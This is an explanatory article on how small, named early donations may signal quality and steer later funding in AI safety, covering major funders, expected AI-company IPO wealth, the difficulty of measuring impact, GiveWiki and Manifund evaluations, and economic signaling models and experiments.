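# How early public donations signal quality and steer later funding in AI safety

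## What is an early public donation, and who funds AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Nonprofits that depend on donations do much of this work. An early public donation is one that a nonprofit receives before its main funding, with the donor's name and the amount made public. Some people in the field think that these donations, even very small ones, influence which organizations later receive large sums. Others worry that they lead donors to copy one another.

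Suppose three people leave their jobs to start an organization that tests whether AI models hide what they can do. They have a web page, a plan and enough savings for half a year. A researcher whose papers most people in the field have read gives them $5,000 through a site that publicly lists the donor's name and the amount. Five months later, a program officer at a large foundation is reviewing the group's application for $600,000 and finds the donation online. The founders have already spent the $5,000. The program officer knows only that the researcher chose to donate, and must decide how much weight to give that choice.

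### Gifts, matches, grants and endorsements

A donation is early if it comes before anyone has promised the organization enough to pay its staff for about a year. It is public if anyone can find out who gave and how much. A friend's private tip might persuade a program officer just as much, but other donors couldn't see or check it.

The researcher's $5,000 covers a few weeks of one salary. Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant. That is 7,200 times as much. A gift of a few thousand dollars buys so little that any large effect probably comes mostly through what other donors do next.

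"Respected" is harder to define. For later giving, it means that later donors think the person is a good judge of this kind of work. That depends on the work as much as on the person, since someone who is excellent at judging experiments on neural networks may have no special insight into a lobbying group.

A matching gift, which is a promise to give in proportion to what others give, looks similar to an early public donation but works differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a large matching program for its staff. For each share that a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, the company adds three, and for newer employees it adds one, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The match gives employees a good reason to donate that is unrelated to the charity's quality.

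A grant usually comes from an institution, after an application and an investigation. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how grantmakers judge the plan and the people, talk to former colleagues and neutral experts, and may pay for only part of the work or promise more money if the group reaches certain milestones. Outsiders see the sum but usually little of the reasoning. A regrantor receives a budget from other donors and grants from it at their own discretion. The choice is personal, as with a gift, but the money is someone else's, so a regrantor who grants $5,000 gives up only the chance to spend it on another project.

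A written endorsement does not itself move any money. On December 1, 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave readers a set of top picks for their donations in *Giving Tuesday* (2026). The same post included a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a policy group that Mowshowitz advises and helps raise money for. Endorsers can explain their reasons and disclose ties like these, while an entry on a donation page often includes neither but does show that someone gave money.

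A gift can also become seed money, which is money a fundraiser already has and announces when asking for more. The $5,000 in the example becomes seed money if the founders mention it when they write to other donors.

### Who pays for AI safety work

In the 2000s, AI safety had very few rich donors. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, got a substantial part of its budget from small donors. Even in 2017, donors gave only about $9 million to the field, according to 80,000 Hours.

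A single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds global health and animal welfare, and has given more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropists together had given less than $5 billion to AI safety by mid-2026. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose guide relies on interviews with Coefficient's staff. The guide is therefore a good source on Coefficient's spending, but less neutral on how badly the field needs more grantmakers.

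The other funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses part-time evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications year-round for AI safety and other work meant to benefit the distant future. Longview Philanthropy runs its own AI program and advises wealthy donors on where to give. Some regrantors work through Manifund, an online platform where anyone can look up a project and see who has backed it.

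Very few people decide where all this money goes. In March 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 counting program heads and advisers. These are rough guesses, but even if 60 people had only Coefficient's $1 billion to allocate, each would have to place nearly $17 million in a year. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, tells 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that when Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

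Hiring grantmakers is slow because funders want experienced people. In May 2026 the writer Scott Alexander, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, asked why funders did not hire some of the many bright young people who want these jobs. A grantmaker he had asked earlier said that recruits needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six years of work experience and a focus on AI safety. Grantmakers this short of time have an obvious use for shortcuts, such as looking for a familiar name on a donation page, which takes a few seconds.

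### The Anthropic and OpenAI listings

The number of people with money to give is about to grow much faster than the number of grantmakers. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes describes three pools of charitable money that consist of this stock:

| Pool | Approximate value | When the money can move |
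|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $80 billion at $95 a share | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges, plus the company's match | $23 billion plus $53 billion at $95 a share | For many employees, not before spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Mostly up to a year after the listing |

All of these values move with the share price, which was $87.64 on November 23. The founders' pledge is the least certain of the three, since Anthropic describes it in its filing as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent. Staff have to wait out a lockup, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell. Even after that, the money may not reach charities quickly, because many employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money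 on.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders have not chosen recipients, and Pollard found charities that fight poverty and others that study wild animal welfare preparing for the same windfall. But even a modest share would change the field. A tenth of the staff pledges, without any match, is $2.3 billion, about twice what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety this year.

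Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and roughly half take part in its giving program, so about 2,600 people will decide where to donate their shares. Most presumably have demanding jobs and have never investigated a nonprofit. Some will leave the choice to advisers. Others will look at what people they trust have already supported, and a public list of gifts by named donors is one of the easiest places to find that.

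OpenAI is further from listing. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By December 1 it had delayed the expected date to the first half of 2027 and cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion because their interest fell short, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company, has committed $25 billion to a range of causes but hasn't said over how many years. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. Stan points out that this figure comes from a model and that nobody has promised the money.

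The older funders depend on the same companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. One commenter reported that Claude estimated the chance of such a crash at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. A crash would leave many large funders with less to give at the same time. A good organization with a respected early donor might then attract no further donors, and it would be wrong to take that as evidence that the organization was weak.

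### What advocates claim, and what worries the critics

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and urged new donors to contribute. Advocates of early public giving argue that a confident donor who publicly backs a cause can signal that it is serious and credible, and that named giving can do things anonymous giving cannot. They also say that small amounts of funding today may move much larger amounts later. When big new funders arrive, they will mostly choose among organizations that already exist, so donors who keep young organizations going now help determine which options those funders have.

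These arguments describe two mechanisms. In the first, the money keeps an organization running until larger funders notice it, which an anonymous gift would do just as well. In the second, the donor's name changes what later funders believe. Success stories about early money often fit only the first. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer program that some Stanford students were running as a side project. It grew into MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 people for careers in AI safety several times a year. The early money may well have been decisive, but it came from the field's largest funder, which did not need another donor's public endorsement to take the program seriously. The case is therefore poor evidence that small named gifts lend credibility.

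Critics worry about the second mechanism even where it works, because donors in AI safety already take many of their cues from the same few funders and advisers. Suppose the program officer approves the $600,000 largely because of the researcher's $5,000. An Anthropic employee then sees two backers, one of them a professional, and adds $50,000. To the next donor, this looks like three separate judgments in the group's favor, though only the researcher examined its work. Economists use the term "herding" for people giving, or declining to give, because others did. Herding saves the later donors a lot of effort if the researcher was right, but if the researcher was wrong, they have given another $650,000 to a weak organization.

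### Prior beliefs, updated beliefs and signals

Whether the gift should sway the program officer depends on what it reveals about the group. Before seeing the gift, the officer has a prior belief about how good a group like this is likely to be, perhaps based on earlier applications. If 20 of every 100 such groups are strong and 80 are weak, the prior probability that this group is strong is one in five.

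Suppose the researcher knows all 100 groups and would give to 10 of the 20 strong ones and 20 of the 80 weak ones. Of the 30 groups with a gift, 10 are strong, so on seeing a gift the program officer should raise the estimated chance that a group is strong from one in five to one in three. This new estimate is the updated belief. The gift is a signal because the researcher gives to half of the strong groups but only a quarter of the weak ones. It is a fairly weak signal, since two out of three groups with a gift are still weak, but it might be enough to make the officer consider an application sooner.

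If the researcher gave to a quarter of the strong groups and a quarter of the rest, out of friendship or because the founders asked, 5 of the 25 groups with a gift would be strong. That is still one in five, so the program officer would learn nothing about a group's quality from the gift, even if the researcher were famous.

The gain in the first case came from private evidence, meaning what a donor knows about an organization that other donors do not. The researcher may have worked with one of the founders, or read a draft that nobody else has seen. A donor who gives only because the researcher gave adds no such evidence, so the program officer should not count that second gift further in the group's favor. The arithmetic also depends on somebody being able to tell strong groups from weak ones, at least in hindsight, which is hard in AI safety.

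## How well can anyone tell whether an AI safety organization does good?

A charity that gives out mosquito nets can find out whether the nets save lives. Researchers can choose 200 villages, give nets to 100 of them at random, and count how many children die in each group over the next two years. Because chance decided who got nets, the nets very probably caused any large difference in deaths. Dividing the cost of the nets by the number of deaths prevented gives a rough cost per life saved, which donors can compare with other charities' figures. GiveWell describes this kind of search in *Discontinuing standout charity designation* (2021), where it says it looks for the few organizations that save or improve lives the most per dollar.

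Nobody can run such a trial on the three-person group that tests whether AI models hide what they can do.

### Why impact is hard to verify

The harm that the group wants to prevent has not happened and may never happen. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter about donors in this field, that human extinction could happen only once, so funders have no past cases to learn from. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, funders cannot tell from that alone whether the group's tests prevented one or there was never going to be one.

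Evaluators also have no comparison group. To measure a grant's impact, they would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who receives a grant to work on a problem that ten other teams are studying. If Alice had done something else, one of those teams might have found the same results, so the grant may have achieved much less than her papers suggest.

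Funders rely on indirect measures, such as how many papers a group publishes or whether AI companies use its tests. Environmental charities also rely on measurements, but most people agree that cleaner water is better. In AI safety, even the choice of measure depends on what a funder expects AI to do. For example, funders will value tests on today's models if they think these models can teach us how to control much stronger ones, but may not if they expect stronger models to behave quite differently.

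Some AI safety work might make things worse. Research that makes AI systems easier to understand or steer can also make them more capable, a side effect that people in the field call a "capabilities externality." Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community, shut down one of its main programs because it seriously doubted whether the program had done more good than harm.

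The best-known dispute of this kind is over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little later, and that the grant may have given a safety-minded funder some influence over the company. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, and therefore about whether it did good or harm, even though they agree on who paid whom and what OpenAI went on to build.

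### The dispute over interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which internal parts of an AI model produce a given behavior. Supporters hope it will let engineers check how a model reaches its answers. In the online thread *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun praised people who had taken on ambitious safety research that did not succeed. One commenter replied that mechanistic interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of the other work its researchers could have done, though Braun listed some of the same research as a good bet.

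In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the results of interpretability research technique by technique. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that a model supposedly relied on. When other researchers replaced layers of a model with random values, the maps barely changed, which suggests that they had not captured what the model learned. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to spend less on mechanistic interpretability. A month earlier, Amodei had argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for spending more.

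Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, the rival approach the article recommends, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which has an interpretability team.

Later events have not settled the matter. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems where it could measure progress. Critics can take this as an admission that the ambitious version failed, while supporters can point out that the team still thinks interpretability is worth doing. Even a complete list of what the research achieved would not answer the commenter's objection, which was about what the same people would have done instead. Experts who have read the same papers can therefore disagree about whether a donor who backed an interpretability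 group in 2021 chose well.

### What the GiveWiki measured

The AI Safety GiveWiki, an online platform first called AI Safety Impact Markets, tried to get around this by scoring donors. Its founders reasoned that people who had spotted good projects early would probably spot more of them. The platform gave donors credit based on how early they gave to a project, how much they gave, and how well evaluators later judged that it had turned out.

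In a worked example of the platform's scoring, two made-up projects each have three donors, and evaluators later give one project 200 points and the other 100. Alex gets a high score for donating to the higher-rated project on the first day. Ash donates two days later but gives the most and gets the highest score. When high-scoring donors give to other projects, those projects rise in the platform's recommendations, which people with no time for research can follow.

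By late 2023, GiveWiki had collected data on donations from 220 donors to 88 projects. Only 36 donors had supplied their own records. Most of the data came from public sources, which mainly cover large funds and well-known organizations. Ninety-two donors had a score above zero. More than 50 donors, with combined budgets of over $700,000, wanted to follow the recommendations, but the site may have redirected much less than that. When those budgets totaled $614,401, GiveWiki told potential contributors that their data might shift some fraction of the money, "probably < 10%," to a better project.

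GiveWiki also had few evaluations to work with. For the round that ended in November 2023, it recruited ten people to score papers, interviews, events and other outputs, but some of them had no time. Only ten outputs got more than one evaluation, and only two of those got more than two. Two organizations scored far higher than the rest, but GiveWiki attributed this mostly to the "optimizer's curse", which means that when someone ranks many noisy scores, the top ones are probably there partly by luck. It dropped those scores and instead used credits that the evaluators had given to whole projects. These ranged from 1,768 for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, to 96 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

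The credits did not account for project costs, partly because the platform had no data on them. A project that spent ten times as much as another for the same result would have received the same credits.

The evaluators' comments illustrate the problems described above. One evaluator was excited about a paper but thought the big AI companies might have published something similar anyway. Another paper, on teaching models to write better code, might have made AI more capable and so done harm. An evaluator thought a theoretical plan for aligning AI was very unlikely to work but highly valuable if it did, and no result available in 2023 could have shown whether that was a good judgment.

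The recommendations also depended heavily on the large funders' views. GiveWiki acknowledged that its top three projects mostly showed what was popular with grantmakers linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The site therefore gave small donors little independent evidence about whether those grantmakers had chosen well.

The founders struggled to find people who wanted to use the site. Many grantmakers they knew had lost their funding in November 2022, and many smaller donors had no trouble finding projects on their own. In 2024 the founders said they would keep the site running but would probably wait until more grantmakers had money and had trouble placing it. The coming wealth from AI companies may create those conditions.

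### How Manifund judged its own grants

Manifund knows much more about its own grants, but it has a reason to think well of them because it uses past successes to raise money for new ones. In 2025, Richardson reviewed several grants for Manifund in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* and called the result "low-confidence hot takes." One grant gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Its audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and it hired more staff.

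Another grant was $9,000 toward a survey of AI safety research. The survey came out on schedule but got about half the upvotes of the previous year's edition. Richardson would still have approved the money, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded it, was less sure it was a particularly good grant. Subscriber and upvote counts measure whether people noticed the work rather than whether anyone built safer AI because of it.

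Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that because a few grants do most of the good, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." One grant in fifty could justify the other 49 if it clearly did enough good, but someone first has to identify that grant. To list its best grants, Manifund asked Claude to rank its grants in hindsight and chose six from near the top. One of the six gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund also publishes all of its regrants, so outsiders can look for the failures.

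Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates a return as a startup investor would. Its example is the research group Timaeus, which raised $599,700 in 2023 and later became part of an organization that received $160 million. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that money, or $32 million, and gets a 53-fold return.

The amount a group raises later is an especially poor measure of whether its early donors chose well, since later funders may have given because a respected person gave first. A weak group with a famous first donor might therefore look like an excellent investment.

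Using this measure also means assuming that interpretability research does good, which is disputed. Manifund's list includes $2,500 for Neuronpedia, whose tools researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inside of models. Manifund takes that use to show that the grant worked, but the commenter who thought interpretability had drawn too many people away from better work might regret that the tools are popular.

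Manifund originally hoped to test projects through impact markets, in which a funder pays for good results after they happen and the project's early backers share the payment. According to *What happened to impact markets*, an account from inside Manifund, small trials were not worth the complication because good evaluators were scarce and coordinating everyone took a lot of effort. Manifund may now evaluate funds before it tries to evaluate charities.

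### What critics of grantmakers want to know

*GiveWell for AI safety* describes a roughly 20-hour attempt to evaluate AI safety nonprofits the way GiveWell evaluates health charities. The evaluator started with more than 50 organizations, narrowed them down to 13 that were working on how to make far more capable AI systems safe, and found that six of the 13 were seeking donations. The evaluator was "pretty unsure" how to rank those six and expected that 100 hours of work would have led to quite different conclusions.

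The large funders had presumably looked at some of these groups but had published little of their reasoning. The author knew that Open Philanthropy had funded one of the 13 but could not tell whether it had rejected the others or never heard from them. Even rejected applicants may not learn why. The director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy turned down, reported not knowing "what criteria or measurement system they're using."

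The director wanted funders to score applications against written criteria, as many government programs do. One grantmaker worried that groups would start doing things just to earn points, such as booking lots of unimportant meetings with congressional staff. Written criteria would probably make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge, but funders still wouldn't know whether groups with more points do more to prevent a catastrophe, which nobody has been able to check.

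### How much weight should another donor's judgment get?

When a donor's own evidence is this poor, it makes sense to look at what others think. Suppose the program officer and the researcher from the earlier example each score the new group from 0 to 10, and each score is the group's true quality plus some random error. If the two errors are unrelated, the most accurate way to combine the scores is:

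combined score = (1 − *w*) × officer's score + *w* × researcher's score

*w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

Here *a* and *b* are the typical sizes of the officer's and the researcher's errors. Suppose the officer gives the group a 4 and is typically wrong by 3 points, while the researcher gives it an 8 and is typically wrong by 1. Then *w* is 9/10, and the combined score is 7.6. If the officer were typically wrong by 1 point too, *w* would be 1/2 and the combined score would be 6. The researcher's judgment should get more weight when the officer's evidence is noisier. An Anthropic employee who has never evaluated a nonprofit and is typically wrong by 5 points should give the same researcher about 96% of the weight.

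But the researcher is judging the same uncertain future as the officer. If the researcher is also typically wrong by 3 points, the officer should weight their two scores equally and give both much less weight than the prior belief. If new groups have an average quality of 3 and typically differ from that average by 1 point, the prior belief acts like a third score of 3 with a typical error of 1. Each score's weight is proportional to one divided by its squared error, so the prior gets 9/11 of the weight and the two people's scores get 1/11 each. The combined score is about 3.5, compared with about 5.4 if the researcher were typically wrong by only 1 point. Two scores this uncertain should therefore change the officer's estimate very little, even if one comes from someone famous.

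The formula also assumes that the two people's errors are unrelated. In a small field, they may have read the same essays and learned from the same teachers. Campos and Schiff mention critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture." If each person's score is typically off by 3 points, the average of the two is typically off by about 2.1 points when their errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the average is typically off by about 2.8 points, so the second opinion adds very little.

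To use the formula, the officer needs to know how often the researcher is wrong. A few people may be much better judges than everyone else. A commenter in Braun's thread thought only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious research proposals, but added that these people often have strong opinions and favorite directions of their own. The obvious way to find good judges is to check how their past choices turned out, but most donors make too few choices for that.

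Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in five new groups is strong, but one in three of the groups the researcher picks is strong. If the researcher has made six gifts and two went to groups that proved strong, that record is almost no evidence of skill, because a judge this good is only about 1.3 times as likely to produce it as someone picking at random. With 60 gifts and 20 strong groups, the figure rises to about 19 times. At four gifts a year, a donor needs 15 years to make 60 gifts, plus the time it takes to learn which of the latest groups were strong.

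## How can a gift tell other donors that an organization is good?

The program officer cannot wait 15 years for the researcher to build a record of 60 gifts. The officer has only one gift to judge by, $5,000 from a named person on a known date. That gift could affect later giving in four ways: by conveying information about the group's quality, by bringing a funding target within reach, by setting an example that people feel they should follow, or by getting the group noticed. Only the first depends on the researcher knowing whether the group is good.

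### Information, thresholds, norms and attention

A program officer who has never met the founders can infer some of the researcher's private evidence from her decision to give. Vesterlund (2002) pointed out in *The informational value of sequential fundraising* that this works only if later donors know both who gave and how much.

A gift can also help by making a project possible. *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fundraising* (Andreoni, 1998) explains how this happens when a charity has fixed costs, such as the equipment a radio station must buy before it can broadcast. Suppose the three-person group needs $600,000 to open, and ten donors would each give up to $90,000 if their gift determined whether it opened. A donor who expects the other nine to give nothing will keep the money, because $90,000 alone achieves nothing. If all ten think this way, the group never opens, although together they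 could have given $900,000. Now suppose a lead donor, meaning the person or body whose gift the fundraiser announces first, puts in $520,000. Any one of the ten can cover the remaining $80,000, so even a donor who expects nothing from the others has a reason to give.

This effect depends on the size of the gift, so it can work even if all ten donors know exactly how good the group is and the lead donor is anonymous. The researcher's $5,000 leaves a gap of $595,000, which none of the ten would fill alone, so a small gift can work in this way only when a group has nearly reached its target.

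People also give because others have given. Colleagues who see the researcher's name may feel they ought to help too, or may take $5,000 as the normal amount. Some donors answer generosity with generosity, which economists call "reciprocity," and some don't want to look less generous than their peers. They can feel this pressure without learning anything about the group's work.

Finally, a gift can get a group noticed. Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, quotes a fundraising consultant as saying that when a big donor comes in, "the smaller donors pay attention." A program officer with 200 applications might first read the one from a group that a well-known researcher has donated to. If the officer then investigates the group properly, the decision rests mostly on the officer's own evidence. Meanwhile, groups that know nobody famous wait longer to have their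 applications read.

All four can produce the same rise in donations after a fundraiser announces a gift, so the rise alone doesn't prove that donors learned anything about the organization.

### Why fundraisers announce gifts

Economists used to find it odd that charities announce gifts. They would call an AI safety group a public good, because everyone who wants the work done benefits from it, whoever pays. A donor who learns that someone else has given can therefore give less. Vesterlund starts from a 1994 result by the economist Hal Varian, in which announcing a gift doesn't help the charity. If the first donor can commit to giving only once, and the second donor will see the amount, the first gives little and leaves the second to make up part of the difference. The charity ends up with less than if it had kept the first gift secret. If the first donor can give again later, announcing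 the gift doesn't change the total.

Fundraisers often announce gifts while a campaign is still running, and even press donors who would rather stay anonymous to be named. Vesterlund quotes the chairman of the trustees of Johns Hopkins University, who explained that "fundamentally we are all followers." Donors' wish for prestige can't fully explain the practice, because a charity could satisfy that wish by publishing their names after the campaign.

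Vesterlund's explanation is that donors do not know how good the charity is, whereas Varian's donors did. In Vesterlund's model there are two donors with the same amount of money. The charity is either good or worthless, with even odds, and only the charity knows which. The first donor can pay to find out. The second donor cannot see whether she has done so, but if the charity announces her gift, he can see its size before he decides on his own. Each donor tries to get the highest value of:

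√(money the donor keeps) + *v* × √(total the charity receives)

Here *v* is 1 if the charity is good and 0 if it is worthless. Suppose each donor has $9,000. If both know the charity is good, each gives $3,000. If neither knows, each treats *v* as one half and gives only $1,000.

If the first donor investigates and learns that the charity is good, she would like to convince the second donor, but a gift of $3,000 won't do it. A donor who had not investigated would also be willing to give $3,000 if that made the second donor believe in the charity and give $3,000 instead of $1,000. The informed donor therefore has to give so much that an uninformed one would not imitate her, which with these numbers is about 43% of her money. She is willing to give that much because money in the charity's hands is worth twice as much to her as to someone who thinks the charity has an even chance of being good.

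| What the donors know about a good charity | First gift | Second gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows that it is good | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Both know that it is good | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| The first knows, and the second sees her gift | $3,870 | $2,565 | $6,435 |

Announcing the first gift reveals that the charity is good, and it also makes the first donor give more than she would like. Because she has already given so much, the second donor gives less than he would have if he had known from the start that the charity was good, but the charity still gets more in total.

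The result depends on the first donor investigating. She would pay up to 19% of her money, or $1,710, to learn whether the charity is good. If finding out costs more than that, she doesn't investigate, the second donor learns nothing from her gift, and the charity gets $2,000 whether or not it announces the gift. If finding out costs less than 5%, it is also possible that good charities don't announce the first gift, the first donor investigates anyway, and the second donor gives nothing. Vesterlund finds this less plausible because a good charity would then receive less than $4,500, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

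### Why a lead gift has to be unusually large

A donor in Vesterlund's model who learns that the charity is worthless has no reason to hide it, because she gains nothing when others give to it. Most real charities are neither worthless nor excellent. Andreoni's 2006 model adds a charity of middling quality, which everyone would like to exist on a small scale. A donor who learns that a charity is middling wants other donors to think it is excellent, because they will then give more to something she also values a little.

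The other donors know that she has this motive, so an ordinary gift won't convince them that a charity is excellent. To convince them, a leader who has found an excellent charity must give more than she would if everyone already knew its quality, and enough that a leader with a middling charity would not be willing to match it.

The leader therefore pays for both the investigation and an oversized gift, so each donor would prefer that someone else lead. Andreoni shows that when investigating costs everyone the same, the richest donor goes first, because a given sum is the smallest sacrifice for that person. If the costs differ and nobody knows whose are lowest, everyone may wait for a while, hoping someone else will lead.

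In AI safety, the people who can most easily judge an organization are often not the ones who can most easily make a large gift. A researcher who already works on tests for AI models can easily judge a new testing group, while a billionaire can easily write a large check. The researcher may not have the money to prove their knowledge in the way that Andreoni's leader does. A fundraising handbook that Andreoni cites recommends a lead gift of at least 10% of the campaign's goal. For a group that wants $600,000, that would be $60,000, and a researcher who gives $5,000 has given less than 1% of the goal.

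### Testing information against reciprocity

Theory cannot show whether real people draw these inferences. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment testing whether followers copy a leader because they learn from her choice or because they want to return her generosity.

In one experiment, 192 students at the University of Nottingham played a game, half as leaders and half as followers. In each of 18 rounds, a computer paired each leader with a follower. Each player could take 40 pence or contribute. A contribution paid both players the same amount, which was equally likely to be nothing, 30 pence or 60 pence. The leader knew the amount and chose first.

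When a contribution was worth 60 pence to each player, even a selfish player gained by contributing. When it was worth 30 pence, a player who contributed lost 10 pence, but the pair gained 20. The experimenters varied whether the follower knew the value of a contribution and whether the follower saw the leader's choice. A follower who already knows the value can't learn anything about it from the leader, so if such followers copy leaders anyway, the reason must be reciprocity or something like it.

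The table shows the average number of contributions in a session, out of a possible 216.

| | Follower sees the leader's choice | Follower does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knows the value | 117.25 | 76.75 |
| Both players know the value | 80.75 | 86.50 |

When only the leader knew the value, showing her choice to the follower raised contributions by about half. Followers contributed 80.6% of the time when they saw the leader contribute, and 7.8% of the time when they saw that she had not. When both players knew the value, showing the leader's choice did not significantly change total contributions.

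In the 30-pence rounds, leaders contributed 75% of the time when an uninformed follower was watching, compared with 15% when nobody could see. They apparently expected the follower to copy them, which would make contributing profitable. When the follower was informed, being watched raised the rate only from 16% to 27%.

Some followers did reciprocate. When both players knew that a contribution was worth 30 pence, a third of followers matched a leader who contributed, and none contributed if the leader had not. But most leaders kept their money in those rounds, and followers copied them. As a result, followers contributed only 9% of the time when they could see the leader's choice, compared with 27% when they couldn't.

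Leaders who contributed in the 30-pence rounds were also doing what Andreoni's leader is tempted to do. An uninformed follower who saw a contribution could infer that the value was probably 30 or 60 pence. The average of the two, 45 pence, is more than the 40 pence a follower got for keeping the money. But a follower who copied the leader in a 30-pence round lost 10 pence. A leader who knew that the value was 60 could not prove it by giving more, because every contribution was the same size. After a leader contributed, followers who copied still earned more on average (91.0 pence) than those who kept their money (85.9 pence).

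*Why Announce Leadership Contributions?* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2001), an earlier version of the study, reported that followers who saw the leader's choice but didn't know the value contributed less reliably than followers who knew it. In the 60-pence rounds, the rates were 76% and 97%. Some of the uninformed followers therefore missed an opportunity that would have paid off for both players.

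In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) let each pair vote on whether the follower would see the leader's choice. Both had to agree, and 81% of pairs did. Followers almost always wanted to see it, while leaders voted against showing it 18% of the time. Pairs that agreed contributed more than twice as much as pairs that did not. That comparison exaggerates the effect of showing the choice, because players who failed to agree gave unusually little. When the experimenters decided for them, showing the choice raised contributions by about 50%. The 2007 study reuses data from those sessions, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

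The inference was also unusually easy in the laboratory. Followers knew that the leader was informed, and they learned the true value after every round, so they could tell within minutes whether copying the leader earned them more. Because both players always earned the same from a contribution, no leader had a reason to back a worthless project. Potters and colleagues mention a more complicated game, run by other researchers, in which players did not behave as signaling theory predicts. They also mention an experiment in which a leader improved results even though everyone had full information. Their own result shows that people can learn from a leader's gift, but a program officer has to learn from one without knowing how carefully the researcher looked, and may never find out the true value.

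### Can a gift of $5,000 be credible?

A leader in the laboratory gave up everything she could have kept in that round, while the researcher gives up $5,000. In Vesterlund's model, a second donor who sees a gift below the 43% mark assumes that the first donor has not investigated, and still thinks the odds are even. Applied literally, the model implies that the program officer should ignore the researcher's gift.

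The 43% comes from a particular formula and a world with two donors, so it shouldn't be used as a rule for real gifts. More generally, a gift is convincing only if it costs the giver more than she could gain by misleading people. Suppose the researcher thinks the group is mediocre but values an extra dollar for it as much as 10 cents of her own money. If her $5,000 gift makes a $600,000 grant 10 percentage points more likely, it brings the group an extra $60,000 on average. That is worth $6,000 to her, which is more than the gift costs. If the gift made the grant only 1 point more likely, the benefit to her would be $600, too little to justify a misleading gift. Small gifts therefore become less trustworthy as program officers give them more weight.

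A small gift can be a stronger signal when the giver has little to spare, and $5,000 is a lot of money for many researchers. Such a giver might value an extra dollar for the group at 2 cents instead of 10. Even a 10-point effect on the grant would then be worth only $1,200 to her, so she would have to think much better of the group before she gave. But other donors rarely know how rich a giver is or how much she has already given that year. The argument also doesn't apply to a regrantor, who is spending other people's money.

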